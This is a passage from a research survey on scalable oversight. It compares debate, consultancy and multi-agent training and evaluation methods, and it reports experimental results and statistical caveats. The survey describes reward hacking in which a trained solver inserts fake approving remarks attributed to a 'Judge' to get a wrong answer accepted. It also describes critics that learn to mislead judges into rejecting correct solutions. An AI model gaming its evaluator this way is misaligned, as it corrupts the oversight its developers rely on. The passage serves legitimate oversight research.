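All of these debates are also free-form, meaning that the models argue in ordinary prose and do not have to divide a claim into steps that the judge can check. Michael and colleagues warned that on some questions both sides might make arguments too complex for a judge to follow. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study the format's limits in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Theorists have proposed more structured protocols to deal with obfuscated arguments, but the experiments described here did not test them.

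### Whether truth pays better than falsehood

For training, the judge's accuracy matters less than the reward the model can expect for telling the truth. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring that directly with the agent score difference:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false).

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the model argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the model argues for that. The two need not add up to one, because they come from separate conversations. If the judge believes a truthful adviser with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is about 0.29.

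Sudhir and colleagues show the problem with accuracy as a measure using a deliberately useless protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose answers to school mathematics problems, it argued for the right one more than 90% of the time, so a judge under OpenTrust would be equally accurate. But the judge would assign a probability of 1 to whichever answer the model argued for, right or wrong, so the agent score difference is zero. A model trained this way would have no incentive to stay truthful.

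Like the agent score difference, Youden's J subtracts the judge's acceptance of false answers from its acceptance of true ones. But the two can differ on the same task. Elasky and colleagues measured J on mistakes the proposer made naturally, which tend to occur on hard questions, while the agent score difference is calculated by having the model argue both sides of every question.

The criticism of accuracy applies mainly to freely chosen answers. When researchers assign right and wrong answers equally often and the judge accepts or rejects them, accuracy is ½ + (a − b)/2, so it rises with J. In a debate between two copies of one model speaking simultaneously, the judge sees the same transcript whichever side is truthful, and accuracy again rises with the advantage of truth.

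Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Debate gave truth the largest advantage, while consultancy did worse than letting the judge decide alone. The experiment was small, and it used models prompted to lie. Models that had learned to deceive might be much better at it.

A larger experiment shows how the OpenTrust problem can arise in practice. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used difficult questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the protocol it proposes, the models look for the source of the disagreement and may change their answers.

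| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 19.6% |
| A debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Two independent advisers | 57.0% |
| Two advisers resolving their disagreement | 62.1% |

The collaborative protocol scored highest, but the judge contributed very little. When the advisers agreed, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The score therefore mostly measures how often the advisers agreed on the correct answer. Always taking the first answer of the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the collaboration. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers generally follow instructions, and they warn that two models can agree on a falsehood, which this judge would almost always have accepted.

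### Judges with opinions of their own

Human judges often start with a view on the topic. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten little-known topics in science and technology and recruited people so that about half began with a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant.

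People's accuracy rose significantly after debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. An earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found a gain after debate (6.9%) and a loss after consultancy (1.3%).

The direct comparison in the newer study is less decisive than those changes suggest, because a significant gain in only one group does not establish that the groups differ. The debate group started 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve. The final scores were 9 points apart, a gap that chance alone could produce with roughly 90 people in one group and 80 in the other.

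AI judges gave mixed results. When not told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop was not quite significant, and it fell about as much after consultancy. Results from an AI judge are therefore a poor guide to how people would do. Both kinds of test also use debaters that have only been prompted to argue, and training may change their behaviour. In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues found that exploiting a judge's blind spots seemed easier to learn than convincing it of a truth it had missed.

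### Choosing the baselines

A test should compare debate with several baselines, because a win against each one means something different. The judge, its instructions and the questions should stay the same in every comparison.

| Baseline | What a win for debate would show |
|---|---|
| The judge solves the question alone | The debaters supplied knowledge or reasoning that the judge lacked |
| The judge sees a proposed answer without argument | The argument helped, beyond the answer itself |
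| One adviser with an assigned answer | Hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time |
| One adviser who chooses the answer | Opposition exposes enough honest mistakes to outweigh the right answers it casts doubt on |
| Two independent advisers | The benefit comes from opposition, not from extra text or computation |
| The critic's own verdict | The weaker judge adds something to the critic's judgement |

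For a developer who wants training rewards, the answer-only baseline is the most important because it needs the fewest model calls. Debate has to beat it by enough to justify the extra calls.

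## Comparing multi-agent training with training one model

A judge who does well on debates between prompted models may do worse once those models are trained to win, because training rewards whatever the judge finds convincing, whether or not it is true. Developers need to know whether a model trained with other agents ends up better than one trained alone. The extra agents require more computation during training, but none once the model is in use.

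### A critic in the training loop

The most careful test of debate training has been in mathematics. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

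One policy played both solver and critic, and the RLAIF baseline had no critic. Both roles could reason privately, but the judge saw only the visible text when deciding whether the final answer was right. A third arm replaced the judge with a program that compared the final answer with the true one, which gives a rough upper bound on what the policy could learn from a perfect judge.

| Arm | What set the solver's reward | Training runs | Peak validation accuracy |
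|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | The judge, after reading the solution | 3 | 72.63% |
| Debate | The judge, after reading the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.74% |
| True answers | A program that checked the final answer | 1 | 77.30% |

The headline result is the performance gap recovered, which is the share of the distance from baseline to ceiling that a method closes:

(debate − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline) = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

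This percentage is a ratio of two small differences, so a small change in either would shift it a lot. The ceiling comes from a single run. Debate would have recovered 37% of the gap if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower.

The 2.11-point gain is uncertain too. The interval bounds in the paper imply a 95% interval for the gain of about 0.7 to 3.5 points, which is too narrow because the analysis treats several answers to the same problem as independent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their 99.87% probability that debate is better is overconfident. The interval would include zero if the true standard error were about 1.6 times as large, and correcting for the same kind of dependence tripled the standard error in Miller's reading test.

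The four debate runs used different settings. Three differed in the critic's word limit, and the fourth had a different prompt. Their peaks were similar, which suggests that the result does not depend on a lucky choice among these settings.

### Why stability matters more than the peak

In the baseline, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak.

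This is more useful than two extra points of accuracy at the peak. Finding the peak of each run requires the true answers, but developers want debate for tasks that have no answer key, where they would see only the reward. In the baseline, developers going by the reward would have kept training while the model got worse. Accuracy at a stopping point fixed in advance would be a fairer main result than peak accuracy, but the paper shows the later accuracies only in charts.

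In the baseline's transcripts, the solver began adding comments to its own solutions in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. During training, the judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss delivers nine letters during the day and a secretary types them from the top of the pile. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch, given that letter 8 is already done. The solver assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and be typed first, which gives 128. It then added a string of approving remarks attributed to "Judge" and "Bob", and the real judge accepted the answer. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 could arrive at any point in the afternoon or already be finished. Late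 in debate training, solutions no longer contained these tricks, though the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

Debate ran at a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and split each batch between the two roles, so after the same number of steps, its solver had trained much less against the judge. Slower training can delay reward hacking by itself. The three baseline runs differed only in their seeds, so they can't show how much of debate's stability came from its slower settings.

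Two results suggest that slowness is not the whole explanation. Debate reached a higher peak, which a delay alone would not produce. Kenton and colleagues also matched solvers and critics from different points in training, and the solver mostly stopped improving against a given critic after about 40% of the run. The plateau therefore looks real, rather than like a slow climb towards the same collapse. A repeat of the experiment would test this much better if it included a baseline with the lower learning rate and half the batch.

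### Other ways to help the judge

Simpler changes did not work as well. In one variant, the judge chose the better of two solutions. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Another variant made the solver write in short numbered steps, which lowered the peak and sped up the decline. In preliminary runs, debate with a critic that never trained did no better than the baseline.

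A second test weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The baseline then deteriorated fastest. Adding a critique slowed the decline, and adding a rebuttal after the critique slowed it further. With both, accuracy was nearly the same as in ordinary debate with the stronger judge. Rebuttals had not helped the stronger judge, so the extra round seems to help only when the judge has room to improve. Training speed may contribute here too, since only about a third of a three-turn batch trains the first solution.

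Kenton and colleagues also prompted the solver to give wrong answers on purpose. Training overrode the instruction with or without a critic, because correct answers were an easier way to earn reward. This is encouraging evidence about the reward, but a prompt is a mild form of misalignment, so the result is only weak evidence about a model that has learned to deceive.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

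The first attempts at debate failed in the opposite direction. The judge was biased towards long critiques, so with no limit on length, critiques grew until the critic won almost every exchange and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues add that the critic has a built-in advantage, because it can adapt its attack to a finished solution while the solver has to prepare for every possible attack.

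When the critic wins regardless of the answer, the solver gets almost the same reward for right and wrong solutions, so it learns little. The researchers therefore limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, not counting its private reasoning, and subtracted a penalty that grew with the number of words over the limit.

The word limit stabilised training but did not make the critic honest. In one version, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because it earned more reward by persuading the judge to reject them. It used bold and capitals and objected to ambiguous wording, though it also found real gaps in the reasoning. A short limit also has a drawback, because some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

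Kenton and colleagues accept a critic that lies, because they discard it after training and keep only the solver's first answer. This is reasonable if correct solutions still get more reward than incorrect ones despite the lies. But the critic can't simply be reused as a trustworthy reviewer.

Making the critic honest may also be less of an obstacle than getting the judge to change its verdict. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained only the critic. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well when its rewards were based on the true answers, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on bringing the judge to the right verdict.

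### Better answers with worse verdicts

In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, the solver improved while the critic increasingly misled the judge. The experiment used debate to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on the harder part of the MATH dataset, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Debate produced more accurate solutions than training without a critic, but less accurate ones than training on true answers. The judge also rejected more and more correct solutions.

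The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In a four-turn version, it first said the solution looked correct and then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

The solver's answers can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse, because the solver learns from differences in reward. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Later, under pressure from the critic, it accepts 30% and 5%. If half the answers are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 70% to 62.5%. But a right answer is still 25 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, so training still favours right answers. The solver stops learning from the verdicts only when that difference disappears.

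Kenton and colleagues say their results differ from the other team's partly because of the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, so the other team limited its output to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. The Google DeepMind experiment used stronger models and harder problems, and trained all the weights.

The rules of the debate are at least as likely a cause. A 768-token critique can be several times as long as the 150 words Google DeepMind allowed, and the four-turn version let the critic speak last. Google DeepMind's critic also dominated when it had no word limit. Both experiments are evidence that a critic will learn to exploit the judge if the rules allow it. But the experiments differ in their models, problems and rules, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed.

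The Qwen results are also preliminary. Each curve came from one random seed, so the ranking of the protocols could partly reflect chance. The team worked harder on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts. When the Qwen model acted as its own judge, the protocols' results no longer differed clearly, apparently because that judge was nearly perfect from the start.

### Earlier training with assigned sides

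The first clear gain from debate training came two years earlier, when it made judges more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained Llama 3 8B to argue about short stories that the judge could not read. Each debater had to defend an assigned answer, so the experiment could not test whether debate taught a model to choose better answers.

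The debaters learned through a version of DPO that used the judge's confidence as well as its choice. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on earlier debates, was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the initial ones. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge did not produce a similar gain.

Two extra baselines help explain the difference. In one, the judge scored each side's adviser separately and the researchers averaged the results. In the other, the judge read both advisers' arguments together, but neither adviser had seen the other's.

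| What the judge read | Accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| One adviser | 68% |
| Two advisers, scored separately | 72% |
| Two advisers, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Hearing both sides, without any exchange between them, accounted for seven points of the nine-point difference between one adviser and a debate. The other two points could come from rebuttal or from training against an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that rebuttal mattered, since one-turn debates were as accurate as two-turn debates.

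Training against an opponent did change the arguments. After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story. The adviser quoted less and repeated itself, though the drop in quotation was barely significant. The debaters' gains in persuasiveness also transferred to another judge, GPT-4o, much more consistently than the advisers' did. This fits the later result in mathematics, where the solver without an opponent learned tricks suited to its judge.

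### Selecting answers instead of training

Full training runs are expensive, and many fail because the protocol is badly designed. In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested a substitute for full training called best-of-N. The model writes many answers and the experimenter keeps the one the judge rates highest, which imitates the optimization pressure of training without changing any weights.

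The experiment sampled 50 solutions to a question, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some versions, 20 rebuttals to each critique. For every path through this tree, the judge estimated the probability that the solution was right. The experiment modelled a stronger critic as one that picks the most damaging of m critiques, and a stronger solver as one that picks the solution with the best score after criticism.

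No further sampling is necessary to vary the pressure. If the experimenter ranks N solutions from worst (1) to best (N) and draws n of them with replacement, the chance of selecting the solution with rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the top-ranked one has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw and an 18% chance with ten. The solver's expected accuracy is the sum of the correct solutions' selection probabilities.

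Arcadia Alignment applied the method to 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and a smaller Qwen model as the judge. Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy on the programming questions, but adding a critic reversed this. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs. A lone solver given as many extra tokens as the debate used did not match the debate's gains on programming and puzzles, but it did better than debate on proofs.

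A stronger critic, selected for damaging critiques, was about as useful as an ordinary prompted one. This seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's preliminary finding that a critic has to train alongside the solver. One possible explanation is that a solver can learn to get past a fixed critic over thousands of training steps, while picking the best of ten or twenty answers applies much less pressure. The best-of-N estimates also became noisier as the critic got stronger, so the test could have missed a small benefit.

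The baseline's worst failure in mathematics was impersonating the judge, a habit that spread across nearly all questions. Best-of-N can't reproduce this either, because it selects among answers the original model already gives, one question at a time. Kenton and colleagues also found that rewards from a judge carried over from training problems to new ones better than rewards from true answers did. They suspect that tricks for fooling a judge generalise more easily than mathematical skill. A protocol that performs well under best-of-N could therefore still fail in training.

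The method is cheap only compared with training a leading model. The full tree cost about $500 per question with Claude Sonnet 4.6, or roughly $14,000 for 28 questions, while the Qwen team estimated that a 100-step training run would cost about $250. The method is mainly useful for testing closed models that outsiders can't train and for discarding protocols that fail even under light pressure.

### Simulated societies

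Other multi-agent methods are designed to teach values directly. Two early ones had models act out social situations, then trained a single model on the results. The papers on these methods reported large gains over standard methods, but neither isolated the effect of having several agents.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, placed 100 language-model agents on a grid. An agent answered a contentious question, its neighbours rated and criticised the answer, and the agent revised it. These exchanges produced 169,000 training examples. The method, called Stable Alignment and first released in 2023, used the examples to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model in three stages: preferring highly rated answers, writing criticism, and correcting bad answers.

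Human raters scored answers to 200 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The adversarial version of the test added a bad answer to the end of each question.

| Training | Ordinary questions | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the good answers | 6.31 | 3.49 |
| RLHF, open-source implementation | 5.69 | 5.22 |
| DPO | 6.54 | 5.83 |
| Stable Alignment, first stage | 6.43 | 6.27 |
| Stable Alignment, all three stages | 7.35 | 8.23 |

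All of these methods used data from the simulated society, so the RLHF baseline's ratings came from simulated agents rather than people. The table compares ways of using multi-agent data, and doesn't show that a society is a better source of feedback than one model or a group of human raters. Liu and colleagues report that interaction data worked better than answers from agents without memory, but that comparison is a small part of the study.

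Another problem with the adversarial result is that the test's format is close to that of the third training stage, which shows the model a question with a bad answer attached and teaches it to respond well. Without that stage, the model scored 6.59. The large gain probably reflects practice on this kind of prompt at least as much as a broader grasp of social values. The test questions were new, but they came from the same collection as the questions in the simulation.

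MATRIX, introduced in *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (Pang, Tang and colleagues, 2024), used one model to play every role in a simulation. The model answered a request, then played the user carrying out the advice and other people affected by it. It also acted as a moderator, rejecting impossible actions and summarising the consequences. The model then used the summary to criticise and rewrite its answer, and SFT taught it to give such answers without the simulation.

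The main baselines were critique and revision (the first stage of Constitutional AI) and RLAIF. GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 100 prompts from each of four datasets, judging each pair of answers in both orders. Counting a tie as half a win, the 30-billion-parameter MATRIX model won 85% to 92% of comparisons with critique and revision, and 81% to 87% with RLAIF. Its lead was smaller over RLCD, a method that trains on pairs of answers from contrasting prompts, and on one dataset it won only 52% of those comparisons.

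Those margins are too large to be explained by sampling error, but the baselines may have been weak. The RLAIF model scored 6.60 on MT-Bench, a general conversation test, below the untrained model's 6.99, which suggests a poorly tuned run. The study's 875 human ratings compared the MATRIX model with GPT-4, not with the Constitutional AI or RLAIF baselines.

The simulation also gave MATRIX more computation and a critique written for each request. A better control would have one model use the same number of tokens to list who its answer might affect, and how, before revising it. Pang and colleagues found that adding roles made answers less harmful. This supports the idea behind the method, but adding roles also adds text about possible harm.

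### Training models to negotiate

Negotiation training addresses the different problem of what a model should do when legitimate aims conflict. Anantaprayoon and colleagues generated 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposing personas. In each episode, a trainable copy of Qwen3-14B negotiated with a frozen copy of itself. GPT-4o-mini scored the settlement by how well it served "Collective Agency", an objective that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. The training changed how the model negotiated but not how it wrote up the settlement.

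One test dilemma involved a therapist whose client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona valued confidentiality and the other wanted justice for the prisoner. The negotiation-trained model proposed guiding the client to come forward voluntarily. The model without this training suggested an anonymous scheme with a legal intermediary, which the test judge, GPT-5.2, assessed as impractical.

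The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the first-named model won, with some randomness in the choice of words.

| What GPT-5.2 judged | Negotiation vs single-agent | Negotiation vs untrained | Single-agent vs untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict resolution, on conflicts | 72.8 | 63.0 | 41.8 |
| Collective Agency, on conflicts | 51.4 | 62.2 | 58.0 |
| Collective Agency, on open-ended questions | 40.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |

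The pattern was similar when the models always chose the most likely next word, with negotiation training winning 67.7% of comparisons on conflict resolution and 38.4% on open-ended questions.

Each method did best on material like its own training data. The conflict test used new dilemmas and personas but had the same structure as the negotiation training, while the open-ended questions were closer to the single-agent training. Anantaprayoon and colleagues point out these similarities, which limit the conclusion to the finding that practice at negotiating improved a model's performance on similar negotiations.

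The 72.8% figure also partly reflects a decline in the baseline, since single-agent training made the model worse at resolving conflicts than it was before training. That decline accounts for nearly two-fifths of the gap between the two trained models on the Bradley–Terry scale. The 63.0% win rate over the untrained model is therefore a better measure of how much negotiation training improved conflict resolution.

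Excluding inconsistent verdicts probably makes the win rates look more decisive. The judge compared every pair in both orders, and the analysis dropped pairs where the verdict changed. If it dropped 30% of pairs and a model won 72.8% of the rest, counting the dropped pairs as ties would lower the win rate to 66%.

It is also unclear whether negotiation caused the improvement. The single-agent baseline used different questions as well as a different method, and the study did not test the components separately. A useful extra comparison would give one model the same dilemma and both personas, ask it for a fair settlement, and train it with the same judge and algorithm. If that model did as well, the improvement would be due to the dilemmas, and the dialogue would be unnecessary. The number of rounds needed to reach agreement doesn't resolve the question, because it was almost the same for the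 two trained models, and a quick agreement may simply mean that one side gave in.

### The missing test on values

The best-controlled evidence for debate training comes from mathematics, where the researchers could check every final answer. The evidence for multi-agent training on values comes mostly from judgments by AI models. No humans evaluated negotiation training, and the human ratings for Stable Alignment and MATRIX did not test whether several agents taught values better than one.

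Success in mathematics may not carry over to disputed moral questions. A critic can point to a wrong step in a proof, and the judge can check it, but a persuasive critic may have nothing comparable to point to on a moral question. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge would find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones in such tasks, and they have not yet tried debate on them.

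Kenton and colleagues make a less direct argument for debate as an alignment method. They hope that more accurate rewards on ordinary tasks will stop models from learning to cheat, and that this will prevent wider misalignment. They see this as debate's main benefit, rather than training on datasets about honesty or deception. The mathematics results support the first part of the argument, since debate reduced one kind of cheating. Testing whether this prevents wider misalignment would require running the finished models through scenario tests and audits unrelated to mathematics.

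A direct test on values could copy the design of the mathematics experiment. A panel of people would first judge a set of difficult requests, and their verdicts would replace the true answers. The researchers would use those verdicts to train the ceiling model and keep them out of the debate and baseline runs. The baseline would use the same requests and judge as the debate, and one version would also match the debate's learning rate and share of the batch. After a fixed number of training steps, people would rate new answers from every arm without knowing which arm produced them.

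Kenton and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute, which is to treat the judgments of a more powerful model that took no part in training as correct. This would help with early experiments, but outputs that mislead a weaker judge can also mislead a stronger one, as happened with the policies trained against small reasoning judges. People would therefore still need to check a random sample from each arm.

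## Comparing groups of models with one model at equal compute

Multi-agent debate runs several models every time someone asks a question, whereas debate or negotiation training needs extra compute only during training. A fair test gives one model the same amount of compute as the group, but researchers define "the same amount" in several ways.

### Counting what a debate costs

Suppose N agents debate for R rounds. The question is q tokens long and each answer is a tokens long. From the second round on, each agent reads every agent's previous answer, including its own. Then

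tokens written = N · R · a, and

tokens read = N · R · q + N² · (R − 1) · a.

In a debate with three agents, three rounds, a 200-token question and 300-token answers, the agents write 2,700 tokens. They read 7,200, of which 1,800 are the question and 5,400 are answers from the previous round, so the total is 9,900. If they reread the whole debate in the last round, the total rises to 12,600. One independent answer uses 500 tokens, including the question.

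| Budget held equal | Cost of the 9,900-token debate | Independent answers one model could give |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 9 | 9 |
| Tokens written | 2,700 | 9 |
| Money, if reading costs a fifth as much as writing | Same as writing 4,140 tokens | 12 |
| All tokens | 9,900 | 19 |
| Delay | Three answers in a row | Three in a row, times however many can run in parallel |

This debate could therefore be fairly compared with either 9 or 19 independent answers from one model. The difference between these two counts grows quickly with group size because of the squared term. Ten agents over three rounds would use 75,000 tokens, enough for 150 independent answers.

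*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) expresses a group's budget as a number of agents by dividing the tokens the group writes by the average number that one independent agent writes. This is simple to calculate, but it leaves out the tokens agents read, which favours groups whose agents exchange many messages. A report should give tokens read and tokens written separately, so that readers can apply their own prices.

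### Which baselines are fair

The standard baseline, often called self-consistency, samples many answers from one model and takes the most common. If the model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, a vote over nine answers is right 73% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 27% of the time. Voting favors the answer the model already gives most often, and it only works when answers can match exactly, as numbers and multiple-choice letters do.

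Advice and refusals rarely match word for word, which makes majority voting difficult. For most alignment questions, the better baseline is therefore to sample several answers from one model and have a selector choose the best. The selector's tokens count towards the compute budget, and the selector should not also be the judge that scores the final comparison. If the comparison matches delay, the natural baseline is self-correction, in which one model revises its own answer.

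He and colleagues add a much harder baseline called pass@n, the share of questions on which at least one of n independent answers is right. A model with a 20% chance of answering a question correctly has an 87% chance of being right at least once in nine tries. No method of selecting among independent answers can beat pass@n, so a group that beats it must have reached some right answers through the exchange between its models. A group that scores below pass@n hasn't necessarily done badly, since a single model would need a perfect selector to reach it.

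### Small models debating exam questions

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran teams of ten copies of a small open model for three rounds. In the debate arm, the agents read one another's answers. In the self-correction arm, each agent revised its own answer without seeing the others. In a third arm, the agents read answers to unrelated problems, to test whether a longer prompt alone changes the result. All three arms ended with a vote. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics with awkwardly large numbers (GSM-Hard) and on difficult exam questions (MMLU-Hard).

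| Arm | GSM-Hard | MMLU-Hard | Tokens per GSM-Hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one answer | 25.6% | 57.3% | – |
| Ten agents, debate | 58.8% | 60.7% | 18,240 |
| Ten agents, self-correction | 61.0% | 66.7% | 5,396 |
| Ten agents, unrelated answers | 63.2% | 65.0% | 13,410 |

Debate seems to have more than doubled accuracy on GSM-Hard compared with a single answer. But agents that corrected their own answers without communicating did slightly better with less than a third of the tokens. This method still used ten agents and a vote, so the result shows that reading other agents' answers didn't help, but it doesn't show that one agent revising alone would do as well. In a separate test closer to that comparison, one agent with ten times the usual output limit did about as well as the debate or better.

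On GSM-Hard, at least one of the ten first answers was right on only 39.7% of the problems, so a vote over them could not have reached 61%. Revision must have produced new right answers. The first prompt asked for at most four lines, so the later rounds may have helped mainly by giving the model more room to calculate.

On MMLU-Hard, at least one of the debating agents ended with the right answer on 74.3% of questions, but their vote was right on only 60.7%. On average, 90% of the agents had settled on the same answer.

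The paper's most dramatic failure is a less reliable result. Ministral 3 8B scored 20.7% on GSM-Hard after debate and 48.3% after self-correction, but Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of this model's apparent decline to answers cut off at the 350-token limit used on that test.

### A judge that graded its own choices

*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) reports the widest published gap. Five small models each drafted an answer to each of 270 questions. In the baseline, GPT-4o picked the best draft. In the debate, agents defended the drafts before GPT-4o picked the winner. The baseline won 82.5% of the time and the debate 13.8%, although the debate used about 2.5 times as many tokens.

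These numbers are weak evidence about whether debate makes answers worse. GPT-4o also judged the final contest, so it was comparing other drafts with one it had already chosen as the best. The paper describes the contests as pairwise, but the win rates of the baseline and the three deliberation protocols add up to about 100%, as if all four had competed at once, so debate's head-to-head record against the baseline is unclear. Every question had a reference answer, and scoring accuracy against it would have avoided both problems. The baseline also draws on five different models, so the experiment doesn't compare a group with one model.

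### One long chain of reasoning

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one agent with five kinds of team, all under the same cap on thinking tokens (those used for intermediate reasoning). Each question required combining several facts. The table shows accuracy averaged over four models and two question sets.

| Cap on thinking tokens | One agent | Debate | Team working in sequence |
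|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.4% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 37.9% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 38.7% |

On average, the teams led only at the smallest token cap, which was too small for either arrangement to reason usefully. With a generous cap, debate and the single agent were about equal. But on the harder question set, with a cap of 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% with debate and 41.9% alone. Asking the single agent to analyse ambiguities before answering raised its score to 45.5%, so much of that lead may have come from making the model think longer.

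A team and a single agent with the same cap may also use different amounts of it. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly twice as much visible reasoning in the sequential team as it did alone. This makes the single agent's results more impressive, but the test doesn't show what it could have done if it had used its whole budget.

Tran and Kiela explain their result with a theorem from information theory. The messages that agents send are computed from the context, so they can't carry more information about the answer than the context does:

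I(answer; context) ≥ I(answer; messages).

This holds for an ideal reader, but a real model overlooks things, and a team might help by filtering or checking what the model reads. When the researchers replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the sequential team did better than the single agent. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent still did better, but by a smaller margin.

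### Small gains at equal running time

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached a more favourable result. They matched methods by estimated running time, including the time to move a model's weights out of memory, and tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 exam questions. A single answer scored 64.3%, a vote over ten answers 68.7%, and a two-round debate between four agents 70.0%. Mixture-of-agents, in which each layer of models combines the previous layer's answers, scored 71.4%.

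Debate's lead over voting is 1.3 points, or 13 questions. If the two methods' scores correlate at 0.5 across questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, so the lead could easily be chance. The 2.7-point lead for mixture-of-agents is more promising. Both leads are probably a little too large, because each figure is the best of several configurations on the same questions. Self-refinement did worse than a single answer here, so using it as the only baseline would have made debate look much better. Bertalanič and Fortuna saw self-refinement do better than a single answer.

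In *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025) matched the number of answers instead, with 16 for every method. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.3% with a vote and 80.2% with its best debate arrangement. On the harder AIME problems, it scored 15.6% with a vote and 16.7% with debate. Debate raised the smallest model's AIME score from 2.2% to 4.4%, which is about one more right answer on 60 problems. Yang and colleagues suggest that debate helps when right answers are too rare to win a vote, which is plausible, but these differences are too small to establish it.

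### When the members hold different facts

In all these tests, every agent could see the whole question. He and colleagues also used HiddenBench to test groups whose members held different facts. In each HiddenBench decision, the facts that all members share point to a wrong answer. Each of four Qwen3.8-27B agents also had some of the facts needed to see why that answer was wrong.

| Protocol | Accuracy | pass@n at the same budget |
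|---|---|---|
| Two-round debate | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| Agents forward only their own facts | 95.9% | 64.9% |
| One agent with all the facts, same budget as forwarding | 94.2% | – |

Forwarding facts beat pass@n by 31 points, while ordinary debate did not beat it. The debaters shared conclusions they had drawn from partial information, and the others adopted those conclusions instead of learning the missing facts.

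The pass@n baseline also needs care here, because each independent agent had only part of the facts and so had little chance of finding the answer. The last row is the more relevant comparison for a developer who can put all the facts in one prompt, and there one agent did almost as well as the group. The case for a group is stronger when the material is too long for one agent to read or when privacy rules prevent it from being combined. Even then, communication can take many tokens. Four agents that organised themselves wrote as much as about 21 independent agents and used around two-thirds of those tokens on coordination.

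On GPQA Diamond, where everyone saw the same question, the same model's debate scored 89.9% and did not reliably beat a single answer.

| Study | What was equal | Main opponent | Result for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertalanič and Fortuna | Agents and rounds | Ten isolated agents with a vote | Equal or worse, at 2.1 to 3.4 times the tokens |
| Kaushal and Singh | The models that wrote the drafts | GPT-4o picks a draft | Much worse, according to GPT-4o |
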